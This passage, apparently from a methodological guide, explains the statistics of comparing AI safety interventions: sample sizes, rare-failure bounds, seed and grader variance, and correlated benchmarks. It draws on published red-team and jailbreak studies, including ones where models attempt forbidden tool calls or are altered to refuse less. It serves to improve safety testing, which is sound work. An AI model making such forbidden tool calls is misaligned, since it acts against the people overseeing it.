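Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) have since used similar calculations to estimate average minimum detectable effects for the 35 medical benchmarks in MedHELM, an evaluation of nine language models. These ranged from 0.7 to 9.2 points on a 100-point scale. The highest was for RaceBias, which tests whether a model recognizes racial bias in medical answers. A typical comparison on RaceBias would detect a true difference of 5 points only about one time in three. Bedi and colleagues say their table supports the conclusion that the differences they found between models are significant, but showing that would require testing each difference.

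Testing many hypotheses raises the minimum detectable effect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details, such as an applicant's religion, that change a language model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. Assuming 20% discordance and the usual 5% significance level, they calculated a minimum detectable effect of 8.9 pp for 200 pairs of applications and 3.1 pp for 1,600. But they tested dozens of possible biases per model, so their actual threshold was often closer to 0.1%, which raises the minimum detectable effects to 13.1 and 4.6 pp.

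### Estimating the discordance rate with a pilot

The developer can choose the margin and the power but has to estimate the discordance rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends estimating it from a pilot with the same models, prompts and scoring as the planned evaluation, then allowing for uncertainty in that estimate.

Suppose both models answer 200 pilot items and disagree on 24, or 12%. The 90% interval for the true discordance rate runs from 8.7% to 16.3%. For a 2 pp margin, the developer would need about 3,490 items if the true rate were 16.3%, compared with 2,570 if it were 12%. Using 2,570 items when the true rate was 16.3% would give a power of only 61%. A pilot of 500 items with the same discordance rate would lower the upper end of the interval to 14.6% and the planned count to about 3,130.

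Knopov and Shvai found in experiments that planning on an upper confidence limit made it much less likely that the final study would be too small. They also show that a tiny pilot can leave the required number of runs very uncertain. From the variation among four training runs, they estimated that a comparison needed 12 runs per method, with a 95% interval of 4 to 3,542.

A pilot gives a poor estimate of the difference between the models. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit computer code, based its plan on the average improvement in 42 pilot pairs, which was 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309. This gave a requirement of 55 pairs per model. Even if the pilot pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about 0.03 to 0.21. The lower end would require more than 1,000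 pairs and the upper end about 17. The developer should therefore use the pilot only to count disagreements, preferably without looking at which model they favour, and base the margin on the decision at stake.

That study's plan also counted pairs when it should have counted tasks. Each model worked on the same 36 tasks 13 times, giving 468 pairs, but results on the same task tended to be alike. Dividing 468 by the correction factors in the study's appendix, which range from 2.4 to 12.4, gives the equivalent of only about 38 to 195 independent pairs.

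### When to simulate

Like the normal interval, these formulas are unreliable when the models rarely disagree. At 1% discordance and a margin of 2 pp, the formula gives 214 items, and the models would disagree on about two of them. If the developer used Tango's more reliable interval, the evaluation would pass only if there were no disagreements or if they split 1–1 or 2–2. This would happen about 29% of the time, not the intended 80%.

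A simulation avoids the problem. The developer picks a discordance rate and a true difference, simulates several thousand evaluations, applies the planned test to each and counts how many pass. If too few pass, the developer adds items and repeats the simulation. When items come in groups, the simulation can draw whole groups from the pilot. Knopov and Shvai checked a version of their formula, adjusted for small samples, in 270 simulated scenarios. Its predictions were never off by more than 2.5 percentage points when each method had at least five runs and the predicted power was at least 20%. They do not trust the formula for fewer runs.

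### Adding items and calculating power afterwards

If a developer with an inconclusive result adds items in batches and stops as soon as the test passes, the error rate will exceed 5%, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. Arcuschin and colleagues addressed this by planning their stages in advance and using a much stricter threshold at the early ones. They also had a rule for abandoning tests that were unlikely to succeed. Together, these measures saved about a third of the cost of testing everything on all the data.

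Calculating power from the observed difference is also a mistake, because the result depends only on the p-value and so adds no information. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a non-significant result always gives less. On the inconclusive benchmark, B's observed lead of 2 pp gives about 25% power, which the developer might wrongly take as evidence that the study was too small to detect a real effect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2001 critique of this practice by Hoenig and Heisey.

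*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* proposes dividing the number of items used by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one. For the developer, this ratio is 500/2,355, or 0.21. The paper presents the ratio as a guide to benchmark design and warns that a value below 1 does not show that two models are equal. The ratio can help plan a larger benchmark, but it adds no evidence about these two models because it too can be calculated from the p-value. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* makes the same point about comparing an effect with its minimum detectable effect after the test has been run.

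Calculating power after the evaluation is legitimate for a margin declared beforehand, because the calculation doesn't use the observed difference. The developer can correctly report that 500 items with 12% discordance had no realistic chance of establishing equivalence within 2 percentage points.

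## Comparing interventions when failures are rare

More effective safety interventions leave fewer failures to count. If a model fails on at most 1% of items, a 500-item benchmark will typically record a handful of failures or none. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) compared models with weaker and stronger safety training, and those with stronger training gave so few harmful answers that their estimated failure rates were unstable. At such low rates, the normal approximation is unreliable, and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points can be larger than the failure rates being compared.

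### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a model passes all n items in a benchmark. If its true failure rate is p and the items are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When a model has no failures in n items, the 95% upper limit p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With no failures in 300 items, the upper limit is about 1%. With 200 items, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of showing no failures (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134).

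*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a reminder to surgeons, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no major blood vessel injury had led to the loss of a limb or death. The highest rate of such injuries consistent with the data ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series.

The rule assigns the whole 5% risk of error to the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval assigns only 2.5% to it, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n. The table compares three such intervals for a model's failure rate on 500 items.

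| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.76% | 0 to 0.74% |
| 1 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.04% to 1.12% | 0.01% to 1.11% |
| 5 | 0.13% to 1.87% | 0.43% to 2.32% | 0.33% to 2.32% |

The normal interval has no width when there are no failures, and it includes impossible negative rates when there is only one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. But for a claim that a failure rate is very low, the exact interval's guaranteed coverage is probably worth the extra width.

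A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is stronger evidence against high failure rates than against low ones. With 500 items, it would occur 0.7% of the time at a true failure rate of 1%, 61% of the time at 0.1%, and 95% of the time at 0.01%, so it hardly distinguishes the last two rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considered a developer who claims to have halved a harm rate. If the original rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that the claim is true.

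### A tenfold difference inside the margin

Suppose A's model truly fails 0.1% of items and B's fails 1%. The difference is 0.9 pp, well within a margin of 2 pp. With 2,000 items, a typical result would be 2 failures for A and 20 for B. If no item defeats both models, the 90% interval for B's extra failures runs from 0.5 to 1.3 pp, so the interventions pass the equivalence test. The difference is also statistically significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.0001). Reporting only that the interventions are "equivalent" would hide the fact that B's model fails ten times as often as A's.

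The scale used to define a margin determines whether it detects this. The table also includes the odds ratio, which compares the two models' odds of failure (failures divided by passes).

| Failure rates of A and B | Difference | Ratio of failure rates | Ratio of pass rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 pp | 10 | 0.99 | 10.1 |
| 8% and 10% | 2 pp | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| 40% and 50% | 10 pp | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

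All three pairs would fall within a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 on the ratio of pass rates. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting passes instead of failures only inverts it. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of failure rates, which is easier to explain.

A margin in percentage points can still be right if it reflects the harm involved. With 1,000 relevant requests a day, A would let through about one harmful output a day and B about ten. If the outputs are insults and the review team can handle ten more a day, the developer could reasonably treat the difference as too small to matter. If they are instructions for making weapons, the developer might accept at most one extra harmful output a month, which makes the margin about 0.003 percentage points. Showing equivalence within that margin would take about 81,000 items even if the two models never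 disagreed.

Detecting the tenfold difference is much easier. For two independent sets of results, the usual formula for 80% power gives

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.009² ≈ 1,060 items per intervention.

Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the normal approximation, has 79% power with 1,060 items and needs about 1,090 to reach 80%. With 500 items, its power is only 28%. Testing both models on the same items helps less than usual, because the models have few shared failures to cancel out. Even if B's model failed every item that A's model failed, the developer would need about 870 items.

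### Ratio margins in use

FDA switched from a difference to a ratio in trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots. Death rates after heart attacks had been falling, so it was no longer safe to assume that the older drugs lowered them by a fixed number of percentage points. Past trials indicated that alteplase, the comparison drug, reduced deaths to at most 0.78 times the placebo rate. A new drug, tenecteplase, had to keep at least half of that 0.22 reduction, so its death rate could be up to 0.89 times the placebo rate, or 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times alteplase's. The trial's upper limit for the ratio of tenecteplase's death rate to alteplase's was 1.104, and FDA approved the drug.

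The same rule would be very lenient for an effective safeguard. Suppose A reduces failures to a tenth of the unprotected rate. If B had to keep half of that reduction, it could fail at 0.55 times the unprotected rate, or 5.5 times as often as A. Requiring B to keep 90% of the reduction lowers the limit to 1.9 times A's rate. The FDA notes that a stricter margin may be appropriate when the older treatment has a large effect.

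The precision of the ratio between two models' failure rates depends mainly on the number of failures, because the standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the models' failure counts. The table shows roughly how many failures are needed from each model for an equivalence test to have 80% power if the true rates are equal.

| Largest acceptable ratio | Failures per model | Items at a 1% failure rate | Items at a 0.1% failure rate |
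|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 340 | 34,000 | 340,000 |
| 2 | 36 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 |

For example, the observed failure ratio in *PresenceBench* is six to one, with a rough 95% interval from 0.7 to more than 200. The FDA suggests monitoring the combined event rate in a trial, without revealing which treatment the events came from, and enlarging the trial if the rate is unexpectedly low, so that it doesn't end with too few events. A developer could do the same by having someone else report only the total number of failures.

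If only one model has failures, the observed ratio of failure rates is zero or infinite. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* argues that such data can still limit the plausible values of the true ratio, contrary to a common conclusion. If A's model fails none of 1,000 items and B's fails eight, the 95% interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's runs from about 1.7 to infinity, which is good evidence that B's model is worse. If neither model fails, the data do not constrain the ratio, though they may establish that the two rates are equivalent within 1 percentage point.

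### When a benchmark makes every method look alike

Different methods can look alike on an easy benchmark or on one that nearly every method fails. These problems are called ceiling and floor effects, and which name applies to which case depends on whether the score counts passes or failures.

Items on which the models never differ also shrink a difference measured in percentage points. If every plausible intervention would pass the same 400 of the 500 items, a 2 pp margin on the whole benchmark allows a 10 pp difference on the other 100. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found no failures in three answers for 81.7% of its prompt-model pairs, and a small subset accounted for most failures. Some prompts with no observed failures may still be informative, since a prompt with three safe answers could have a failure rate of up to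 63%.

US drug regulations have recognized a similar problem since 1985. They point out that two drugs may look similar because both worked or because neither did, and ask companies to explain why the drugs should be considered effective. What separates the two explanations is whether the trial had assay sensitivity. A developer can test a benchmark for it before comparing A with B:

1. Choose a known good intervention and a known bad one, based on evidence from outside the benchmark. The bad one can be the model with no intervention.
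2. Declare the smallest gap the benchmark should show between them. It should be larger than the equivalence margin.
3. Score both on the planned items with the planned grader.
4. Use the benchmark only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the gap is above the declared minimum.

Suppose the gap between the unprotected model and the known good one must be at least 5 pp. The unprotected model fails 60 of 500 items and the good one fails 10, including eight that both fail. The gap is 10 pp and its interval runs from 7.3 to 12.7 pp, which is entirely above the minimum, so the benchmark passes. If the unprotected model failed only two items and the good one failed none, the benchmark would be useless for comparing interventions. The two models would pass an equivalence test with a 2 pp margin even though one of them has no safeguard.

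A benchmark that detects a large gap may still miss a small one, so a weakened version of the good intervention, with a true gap closer to the margin, provides a more demanding check. Kaur makes the related point that if a test elicits harmful outputs equally often from safe and unsafe models, it gives no evidence of which kind it is testing, however high its success rate.

### Harder items and more answers

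Harder items produce more failures. If they raised the two failure rates from 0.1% and 1% to 1% and 10%, the same formula would require about 100 items per intervention instead of 1,060. This assumes that the tenfold ratio on hard items also holds on ordinary ones, which the developer should check where failures are common enough to count. Selecting hard items because A's model failed them would make B look better even if it were no safer. Choosing them with a third model avoids this particular bias.

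Sampling several answers per item can reveal occasional failures, but no single number of answers is always enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and that using three answers raised agreement to 95%. Luo and Gowda tried up to five answers and concluded that about three reveal most of the observable harmful behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns after roughly 20 to 50 answers. These numbers may be adequate for common failures, but 20 answers to a prompt without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, and 50 with a rate of up to 6%.

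In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They compared one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word or word fragment, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
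|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked identical with one answer per request but were 10 percentage points apart with 10,000. But part of the increase could come from grading errors. If the automated judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 answers. The developer should have people read a sample of the flagged answers before relying on such a comparison.

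Collecting more answers per item also can't replace testing more items. If a model gives 20 answers to each of 500 items without a failure, its average failure rate on those items is probably below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But the developer has sampled only 500 requests, so the model could fail every time on up to 0.6% of requests of this kind.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers. They draw answers from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

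For example, suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives the same answer once in ten. In 500 tries, the copy would produce it about 50 times, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, the original's true rate. With ordinary sampling, 500 tries of the original would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time. In experiments on harmful requests, sycophancy and invented facts, importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

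The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and the copy must be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. If the copy rarely produces one kind, a modest sample will usually underestimate the risk. In a comparison of interventions, a copy that works well for A's model may work badly for B's and make B look safer. The published checks also provide little evidence about the smallest estimates. Some are below one in a billion, which 10,000 ordinary answers cannot verify, and the checks excluded requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm.

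When Angell and colleagues had another model make small changes to the wording of the requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A comparison based on one wording per request could therefore favour either intervention by chance.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied transformers of one to four layers and estimated the probability that a particular token (a word or word fragment) becomes the model's top choice, not the probability of a harmful answer. These probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. It uses a model fitted to the network's internal activations,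 and a poor fit biases the result.

The best method depended on whether underestimates or overestimates counted as worse. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero, while a method that treated parts of the internal activations as independent tended to overestimate. Two estimates of zero would make A and B look equally safe even if their true rates differed tenfold. The developer should therefore first check the estimator on both models, using failures common enough to count directly.

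## Accounting for training runs, sampled answers and graders

Adding items to a benchmark makes a comparison more precise, but only for the particular models, prompt wording and grader that produced the scores. Another training seed, a second sample of answers, a different wording or a different grader would each have given somewhat different scores, and whether that matters depends on the claim being made.

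| Source of variation | Claim about two finished models | Claim about two methods | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Not affected | Affected | More trained models per method |
| Sampled answers | Affected | Affected | More items, or more answers per item |
| Prompt wording | Affected if the claim covers other wordings | Affected if the claim covers other wordings | More wordings |
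| Grader | Affected | Affected | Checking the grader against people |

Only a claim about the two methods themselves needs several training runs of each, and each run must repeat every random stage of the method. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed and then fine-tuned with five further seeds. On all three tasks, the fine-tuning seed accounted for more of the variation in accuracy than the pretraining seed. Most safety interventions start from an existing base model, so a developer who limits the claim to that base model needs to repeat only the safety training.

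### The run term and the item term

Let r be the number of runs per method, n the number of items, p_d the discordance rate, and σ the standard deviation of a method's average score from one run to the next. The variance of B's lead over A is then

2σ²/r + p_d/n.

Adding items shrinks only the second term. If σ is 1 pp and the developer has one run per method, the run term is 2 pp², while the item term for 5,000 items at 12% discordance is only 0.24 pp². The standard error is √2.24, or 1.50 pp. The 90% interval around B's observed lead of 0.4 pp runs from −2.1 to +2.9 pp for the two methods, compared with −0.4 to +1.2 pp for the two finished models.

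With one run per method, the standard error would be 1.41 pp even with unlimited items, and the interval would extend 2.33 pp on each side, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 2 pp. Using ten benchmarks doesn't solve this, because a lucky run can raise the scores on all of them. The table shows the power at a 2 pp margin if the methods are truly equal and the variances are known.

| Runs per method | 5,000 items, claim about similar items | Claim about these items only |
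|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 28% |
| 3 | 35% | 58% |
| 5 | 61% | 87% |
| 10 | 83% | over 99% |

The middle column is slightly pessimistic, because part of the 12% disagreement is specific to individual runs and would average out over several of them. The last column leaves out the item term, which Knopov and Shvai show is correct when every run uses the same benchmark and the claim is only about that benchmark, since the spread among runs then contains all the relevant uncertainty. On a sentiment test of 872 sentences, wrongly adding the item term would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. The narrower claim needs fewer runs, but it doesn't establish how the methods compare on other items.

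### How many runs to plan

Knopov and Shvai's design rule has the same form as the one for items. For 80% power when the methods are equal, each method needs

r ≥ 8.56 × 2s²/m²

runs, where s is the standard deviation among runs of one method and m is the margin. With s at 1 pp and m at 2 pp, the answer is 4.3, which rounds up to five. A refined version uses the t distribution to allow for the uncertainty in estimating s from a few runs, and this raises the answer to six.

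The refined version is still an approximation and fails with very few runs. It gives a power of zero in some cases where exact calculation gives as much as 31% with two runs or 21% with three. With five runs, it underestimates the exact figure by at most 4.5 percentage points in cases where it predicts at least 20% power, and with 12 runs by at most 1.4 points. The exact figure is for a test that assumes both methods vary equally from run to run. Knopov and Shvai recommend Welch's test, which does not assume this and has slightly less power, so their approximation is within 3 points of the power of Welch's test. They advise using at least five runs per method even when the formula gives fewer.

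The estimate of 12 runs per method mentioned earlier came from an experiment with two runs of each of two methods for training image models. The scores differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. In a simulation with similar variation between runs, two identical methods passed the equivalence test only about 3% of the time. Using 12 runs per method would give 80% power only if the methods were identical. If the true difference equalled the observed one, power would be 36%, and reaching 80% would take about 42 runs per method.

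The 1 pp figure for the developer is invented, and real values vary widely. Among the BERT copies, which shared a training recipe, the standard deviation was 0.2 pp on one task and 6.1 pp on another. With a 1 pp margin, the second task would require 636 runs per method.

Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest starting with a pilot of four to six runs per method and excluding those runs from the final test. They tried this on 1,000 copies of a small image classifier trained from different seeds. When they used the standard deviation from a five-run pilot to choose the number of runs, the final test had 60% to 66% power instead of the target 80%. Using an upper 80% confidence limit for the standard deviation raised power to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

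Some of those 1,000 copies were much worse than the rest, and a pilot of ten runs would include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time. Missing such runs is a bigger problem for safety research than the loss of power. If one in 20 runs of B produced a model with no working safeguard, five runs would include no such model 77% of the time, and B could easily pass a test of equivalence to A based on averages. Knopov and Shvai recommend checking each run for such failures and treating their frequency as a separate question.

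### An experiment in which the seed changed the winner

Singh tested how far this kind of luck can decide a comparison between GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing a language model, here to 4 bits per weight. Both methods adjust the compression using a small sample of text called the calibration sample. Singh drew five calibration samples of 128 passages from the same collection, each with a different random seed, and gave both methods the same samples. Testing four models on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, gave eight comparisons. In five of them, the method that scored higher with one calibration sample scored lower with another.

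For example, GPTQ averaged 74.3% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B, and AWQ averaged 73.7%. That 0.6 pp gap is small compared with the spread across the five calibration samples. GPTQ's scores spanned 4.8 pp and AWQ's spanned 3.5 pp, which suggests standard deviations of roughly 2.1 and 1.5 pp. By Knopov and Shvai's rule, showing equivalence within 2 pp on these problems would then take about 15 calibration samples per method, rather than five.

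If two methods were equally good and each seed had an even chance of favoring either one, five seeds would give conflicting winners 94% of the time. The count of five out of eight therefore mainly shows that the gaps between the methods were small compared with the noise from the seeds. Singh's estimates of the noise are more informative. On MMLU, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of items, while on GSM8K the two were similar.

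Averaging over the five seeds made the rankings much more stable. When Singh resampled seeds and items together, the ranking of the averages changed in fewer than 5% of resamples for six of the eight comparisons. He cautions that this doesn't show that five seeds are enough in general. Redrawing a calibration sample is a much smaller change than retraining a model, so results could well vary more across training runs of a safety intervention.

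### Repeated answers are not new items

Suppose the developer collects ten answers per item from each model on one 500-item benchmark, then analyses them as 5,000 separate pairs. At 12% discordance, this gives a standard error of 0.49 pp for B's lead, which is too small because answers to the same item tend to be alike. In the earlier case where random variation in the answers accounted for 0.10 of the 0.12 discordance rate, the variance per item after averaging the ten answers is 0.03, so the correct standard error is √(0.03/500), or 0.77 pp. With an observed lead of 1 pp and a margin of 2 pp, the models would wrongly pass the equivalence test, because the 90% interval would be calculated as 0.2 to 1.8 pp instead of −0.3 to +2.3 pp.

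In general, treating K repeats of each item as independent understates the variance by a factor of

1 + (K − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between repeated B-minus-A differences on the same item. Here ρ is 0.02/0.12, or 0.17, and the factor is 2.5.

Researchers can correct for this in several ways:

- **Clustered standard errors.** Average the differences within each item, then calculate the standard error from those averages. If the items include ten rewordings of one request, the whole group is one cluster.
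- **Resampling whole clusters.** Run the bootstrap on items or groups, keeping all their answers together.
- **Permutation within tasks.** Shuffle the labels "A" and "B" only among results on the same task.

The choice of cluster can change the conclusion. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "uncensored" versions that third parties had modified to refuse less. Each model attempted each of 30 authorized security tasks five times. The uncensored version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 21 of its 150 attempts (14.0%), and the official version in one (0.7%). If all the attempts were independent, p would be below 0.0001. But the 21 successes could have come from as few as five tasks, and a sign test on five tasks that all favoured the same model gives p = 0.0625.

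David and Gervais paired the attempts by task and used what they call task-blocked tests, which don't treat every attempt as independent. In a permutation test, shuffling single attempts within a task is enough for a claim about these 30 tasks. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, the researcher should swap all five attempts together. The five seeds varied each model's behavior during an attempt but not its training, so they provide no evidence about the method of removing refusals in general.

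Resampling items does not account for variation between training runs either. Knopov and Shvai simulated methods whose scores varied by 1 pp from run to run. When they resampled only items, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference between the methods about 53% of the time, regardless of how many runs were averaged. Resampling runs as well raised this to about 84% with two runs per method and 94% to 95% with five to eight. Three runs allow only ten distinct resamples, so *The Deterministic Horizon* reports standard deviations instead of bootstrap intervals.

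### What survives with one answer per request

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refrain from carrying them out through tools, such as a command that queries patient records. They ran six models under a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. They collected about 756 answers for each model and prompt, or nine for each of 84 requests. For each model, they compared every pair of prompts on how often the model avoided forbidden tool calls. Of these 18 comparisons, 16 showed a significant difference after a Bonferroni correction.

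Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their test ignores the correlation between repeated runs and therefore understates the standard errors. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, which left about 84 answers per model and prompt. Thirteen of the 16 differences remained significant, including all six between the neutral and safety-stressing prompts. The three smallest differences were no longer significant.

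That is good evidence for the larger effects, such as GPT-5.2's rise from 31% to 73% when the prompt stressed safety. It is weaker evidence for the smaller ones, because the check appears to use the ordinary 5% threshold. With 84 answers per prompt, DeepSeek V3.2's rise from 21% to 38% gives a p-value of about 0.016, well above the corrected threshold of 0.0028. The 84 requests are also related, since they combine seven scenarios, six fields and two wordings.

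Discarding eight of the nine answers to each request is safe but wastes data. Averaging the nine answers and then comparing the prompts request by request would use all the data and take advantage of the pairing, which the published test ignores. Ignoring the pairing tends to make standard errors too large, so it is hard to tell how far off the original p-values are without reanalysing the data.

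The study also reports that blocking forbidden tool calls did not detectably change how often the models attempted them. According to the introduction, models attempt such calls at the same rate whether or not blocking is active. But according to the results section, the largest difference was 4.5 pp and the minimum detectable effect was 10 to 13 pp, so a smaller deterrent effect remains possible. Even that minimum detectable effect assumes independent answers.

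### Prompt wording and scoring rules

In *Mind the GAP*, the choice of system prompt could also change which of two models did better. The table shows how often these models avoided forbidden tool calls.

| System prompt | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 21% | +10 pp |
| Stresses safety | 73% | 38% | +35 pp |
| Encourages tool use | 16% | 50% | −34 pp |

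Much of DeepSeek's improvement in the last row came from using tools less often, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Running more requests under one prompt would not have revealed the reversal. A developer who controls the system prompt should test with the prompt the product will use. If customers will write their own prompts, the developer needs to test a range of them. Three prompts are a very small sample for a claim about prompts in general.

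The rule for extracting an answer from the model's text can matter just as much. While checking his evaluation software, Singh found that changing this rule raised one uncompressed model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.232 to 0.566, with no change in the model's output. This increase of 33 percentage points was larger than any effect of compression in his study. He then compared five alternative evaluation settings with a reference setting, and each changed the results on 0.84 to 1.59 times as many items as compression did. The study was exploratory and covered one small model, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but it is a strong reason to score both interventions with identical software and settings.

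### How a grader can hide or create a difference

A grader can wrongly flag safe answers or miss harmful ones. If it flags a share f of the safe answers and misses a share u of the harmful ones, a model with a true failure rate of p receives a measured rate of

f + p(1 − f − u).

When f and u are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − u, which is the shrinkage described earlier. If the error rates differ between the models, grading errors can also create a false difference or completely hide a real one.

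| True failure rates of A and B | Grader's errors | Measured rates of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 8% | Flags 1% of A's safe answers and 4% of B's | 8.9% and 11.7% |
| 8% and 12% | Misses a third of B's harmful answers | 8% and 8% |

The grader could overcount harmful answers from B's model if the model explains why a request is dangerous and the grader scores the explanation as help. It could undercount them if the model surrounds harmful instructions with warnings that make them look responsible. Adding more items would narrow the confidence interval around the measured difference but wouldn't remove the bias from these errors.

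A grader that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can still be biased. Cartagena and Teixeira used fixed rules to detect forbidden tool calls and tested them on legitimate requests, where any flag would be an error. The rules flagged none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs but 14.2% of DeepSeek's. If each model's error rate were the same on the harmful requests, DeepSeek's neutral-prompt score would rise from 21% to as much as 35% and GLM-4.7's from 23% to at most 28%, which could reverse their order. Cartagena and Teixeira regard these corrections as upper limits because the harmful requests were less borderline.

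High overall agreement between graders doesn't rule out this problem. In the same study, a separate set of rules for recognizing refusals in text agreed with a language-model judge 97.1% of the time. Of the 140 disagreements, 135 were refusals that the rules had missed. These would hardly affect the comparisons if they were spread evenly over the six models, but if they all came from one model, they could amount to about 17% of its answers. The judge was GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested.

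The developer can estimate f and u separately for each model by having people grade a random sample of its answers without knowing which model wrote them. The corrected failure rate is the measured rate minus f, divided by 1 − f − u. However, the correction adds uncertainty. If people find that the grader wrongly flagged 8 of 200 safe answers from B's model, the 95% interval for f runs from about 2% to 8%, which is too imprecise for a 2 pp margin. If the models appear to disagree on 60 items of a 500-item benchmark, it may be better for people to grade both models' answers to all 60 and to a random sample of the other 440. The sample is needed because the grader may have missed a failure that only one of the models made.

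## Combining results from correlated benchmarks

Ten benchmarks give ten separate pieces of evidence only if their chance errors are independent. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, one of two equally good interventions will often win on most of the benchmarks, and the usual confidence interval for the average difference between them will be too narrow.

### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

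Score correlation measures how closely scores on two benchmarks are related across many models. It is high if, for example, models that do well on a benchmark of harmful requests usually also do well on a benchmark of truthfulness.

Error correlation, the only kind of correlation that invalidates a test, describes a single comparison. On each benchmark, B's observed lead differs from its true lead by some chance error. The errors on two benchmarks are correlated if they would tend to move in the same direction when the whole study was repeated.

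Suppose scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across 100 models, because larger models do better on both. The developer compares two finished models, A and B, which have the same true pass rate as each other on each benchmark. The benchmarks share no items, so B's lead on each depends on a separate draw of 500 items. Winning on the first doesn't change B's chances on the second, so the error correlation is zero and the sign test works as intended.

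Errors become correlated when the benchmarks share a source of error:

- **Training luck.** One unusually good run of B can raise its scores on all ten benchmarks. This affects claims about the two methods but not claims about the two finished models.
- **A shared grader.** A grader biased against B's model costs B ground on every benchmark it scores. This affects both kinds of claim.
- **Overlapping items.** If two benchmarks of equal size have half their items in common, the item errors have a correlation of 0.5. Counting each item once removes the problem.
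- **One behaviour measured repeatedly.** Suppose B is 3 pp better at refusing to help with cyberattacks and 3 pp worse at resisting sycophancy. If six benchmarks measure the first behaviour and four the second, B will probably lead 6–4, although each intervention is better at one behaviour. This affects claims that go beyond the ten benchmarks.

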